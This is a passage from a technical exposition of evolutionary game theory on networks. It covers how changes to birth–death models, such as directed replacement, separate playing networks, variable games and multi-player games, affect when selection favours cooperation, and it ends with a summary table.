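The overlap between the two networks affects the share of cooperators in the Snowdrift game. With g = h = 4 and b/c = 2, the equilibrium share under birth–death updating is 0.72 when the overlap is two, compared with 0.67 in a well-mixed population and 0.83 when the networks are identical. The effect reverses if b/c is below 3/2.

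On networks that are not regular, the pair equations still follow replacement, and the playing network enters only through J. Chowdhury solves the case in which a fraction α of games are with random members of the whole population and the rest are with neighbours. A threshold R for purely local play becomes

R / [1 − α − αR/(N − 1)],

provided that the denominator is positive. On the six-node path with threshold 1.06, playing 10% of games at random raises it to 1.21 and playing half of them at random raises it to 2.70. Above 82%, no benefit is large enough.

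With exponential fitness, this mixture is exactly the original game with benefit (1 − α)b and cost c + αb/(N − 1). At α = 1 the benefit is zero, and the game is an invasion process with a fixed r at every selection strength. In this model, therefore, local replacement breaks the equivalence only if play is local too.

### One-way replacement

Weights on undirected edges change the numbers in the pair equations but not the method. The neutral process is also still an invasion process when edges are one-way, but reproductive values then come from solving a set of N equations instead of from the 1/s_i formula.

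For cooperation, it now matters whether individuals help those they can replace or those who can replace them. A directed cycle, where each individual's offspring can replace only the next individual, shows the difference exactly. Suppose each cooperator helps one other individual and fitness is exponential. The descendants of a single mutant form one block. The cooperator at the front of the block can extend it, and the defector just behind it can shorten it.

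If cooperators help the individual behind them, the cooperator at the front gets no help, because the individual ahead of it defects. The defector behind the block gets help from the first cooperator. The cooperator's payoff is lower by b + c for every size of the block, so the game is exactly an invasion process with

r = exp(−δ(b + c)).

If cooperators help the individual ahead of them, the cooperator at the front gets help from the cooperator behind it, while the defector behind the block gets none. As long as there are at least two individuals of each type, the cooperator's payoff is higher by b − c. With only one individual of either type, it is lower by c. Multiplying the ratios for all block sizes gives

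ρ_C / ρ_D = exp(δ[(N − 3)b − (N − 1)c]).

On the directed cycle, birth–death updating favours cooperation at any selection strength if b/c is greater than (N − 1)/(N − 3), which is about 1.29 for ten individuals. An individual's offspring and help go to the same neighbour, as they do with fixed donations, which never favour cooperation on undirected networks. But on the directed cycle, the recipient cannot replace its helper.

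Chowdhury studies directed networks on which individuals draw their payoffs from those they can replace, as in the first version of the cycle. Cooperation then requires b > c at every selection strength, and weak selection never favours cooperation on networks with three or fewer nodes. The lowest possible thresholds on larger directed networks are unknown.

### Reproduction in proportion to contact

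If individuals with more contact also reproduce more often, the probability that i's offspring replaces j may be proportional to F_i w_ij instead of F_i p_ij. This changes the neutral process from the invasion process to link dynamics, in which every node has reproductive value 1/N.

With fixed fitness on an undirected network, the mutants' chance of gaining a node in this model is r times their chance of losing one in every configuration, because both depend on the total weight of the edges between mutants and residents. Every undirected network therefore has the same fixation probability as a well-mixed population, and the star no longer amplifies selection.

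For games, the pair equations still work with w_ij as the rate of copying in both directions. But the six-node path no longer has protected nodes, because neighbours now copy each other equally often. Chowdhury finds that, with averaged payoffs, the benefit then works against cooperators on every example network that otherwise favours cooperation, but has not proved this for all weights.

If individuals also add up their payoffs, weak selection never favours cooperation on any undirected network. The proof is the same as for fixed donations, with w_ij in place of γ_ij.

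### Games that change

The game itself may vary with the seasons, between pairs of individuals, or in response to what the players do. In Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, each pair switches between games at random times, regardless of strategy. Under weak selection only the average game matters. Pi and colleagues set R = 1 and P = 0 and measure how tempting defection is by

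D = (T − R) + (P − S).

On a large regular network with death–birth updating, selection favours cooperation if the average of D is below 2/(k − 1).

The same averaging works under birth–death updating, because first-order effects depend only on expected payoffs. The condition R + S > T + P then applies to the average game, so the average of D must be negative. With four neighbours, the limit is 0 instead of 0.67.

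Mixing games can give cooperation a threshold that the donation game alone lacks. Suppose pairs play the donation game with probability p and the Snowdrift game otherwise, with the same b and c in both. On a large regular network, birth–death updating favours cooperation if

b/c > 3/2 + 2p/(1 − p).

The threshold is 3.5 if the two games are equally common and 19.5 if 90% of games are donation games. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* finds a similar effect under death–birth updating. The donation game alone has no threshold on a star under that rule, but adding any share of Snowdrift games produces one.

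That paper also considers games that respond to behaviour, and notes earlier work in which such changes helped cooperation under birth–death updating. A simple case shows why. Suppose a cooperator's help is worth b₁ if its partner also cooperates and b₂ if the partner defects, and the game adjusts as soon as either player's type changes. Two cooperators then earn b₁ − c each, a cooperator facing a defector earns −c, and the defector earns b₂. These are fixed payoffs of a single game. On a large regular network, R + S > T + P becomes

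b₁ − b₂ > 2c.

With c = 1 and b₂ = 3, cooperation needs b₁ above 5, although neither donation game on its own would favour it.

If the game adjusts slowly, payoffs also depend on earlier types. Types still spread by the invasion process at neutrality, but the current configuration alone no longer determines fitness. A calculation must also track the games, or trace the ancestors of individuals from earlier steps.

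### More strategies and more players

Two ancestral lines are enough if each individual's type adds a separate amount to a payoff, as in the donation game. Most other two-strategy games require three lines to find ρ_A alone. The condition for ρ_C > 1/N in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* includes the meeting times of three lines only in a term multiplied by S + T − R − P, which is zero in the donation game.

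Comparing ρ_A with ρ_B removes the third line for two-player games, but not always for games with more players. If we write the two types as +1 and −1, exchanging them reverses the sign of every product of an odd number of types, so these products cancel in the comparison and products of an even number remain. In a game with d players, a payoff can depend on the product of all d types, and the competitor's type adds another factor. Two-player games therefore give products of at most three types, so only products of pairs remain after the comparison, while three-player games can also leave products of four.

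However, pairs can be enough for groups of any size. This holds in a public goods game where each contribution adds the same amount to the pool, because payoffs are then sums of separate effects. Pairs are generally not enough if the group gets the good only when all members contribute. In Chowdhury's biological example, microbes that release a useful substance may produce it, or take it up, at rates that depend on its concentration. Payoffs can then depend on several neighbours' types jointly.

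Having more than two strategies changes nothing if mutations are so rare that only two types are present at once, because each contest is then an ordinary two-strategy game. If three or more types compete at once, the payoff difference on an edge generally depends on the types of both competitors and of their contacts, which again requires three lines. Two lines are enough if each strategy has its own cost and gives its own benefit to any partner.

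On large regular networks, the replicator equation on graphs covers any number of strategies. With separate networks for playing and replacement, Ohtsuki and colleagues find that the added payoff becomes

g_ij = l(a_ii + a_ij − a_ji − a_jj)/(gh − 2l)

under birth–death updating. As the overlap l shrinks, the added payoff disappears and the equation becomes that of a well-mixed population.

### What survives each change

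Every row of the table uses birth–death updating. The last column is for the donation game under weak selection with mutants placed at random, unless it lists another game.

| Changed assumption | Neutral process | Weak-selection calculation | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs summed over neighbours | Invasion process | Pairs are enough, with payoffs multiplied by s_i | Needs b > c; worse than with averaged payoffs on the stars above |
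| Fixed total donation | Invasion process | Pairs are enough | Never favoured on undirected networks |
| Separate playing network | Invasion process on the replacement network | Pairs are enough; only J changes | Not favoured on large regular networks |
| One-way replacement | Invasion process with different reproductive values | Pairs are enough | Depends on who receives the help |
| Reproduction in proportion to contact | Link dynamics | Pairs are enough, with equal copying rates in both directions | Never favoured on undirected networks if payoffs are summed; open if they are averaged |
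| Game varies regardless of strategy | Invasion process | Uses the average game | Same as in the average game |
| Game responds to strategies at once | Invasion process | Same as for a fixed two-strategy game | Favoured on large regular networks if b₁ − b₂ > 2c |
| Game responds slowly | Invasion process | Must also include past types or current games | No general rule |
| More than two strategies at once | Invasion process with several types | Pairs are enough only if effects add up; otherwise three lines | Depends on the game |
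| More than two players | Invasion process | Pairs are enough if effects add up; otherwise larger groups of lines | Public goods games can favour it |
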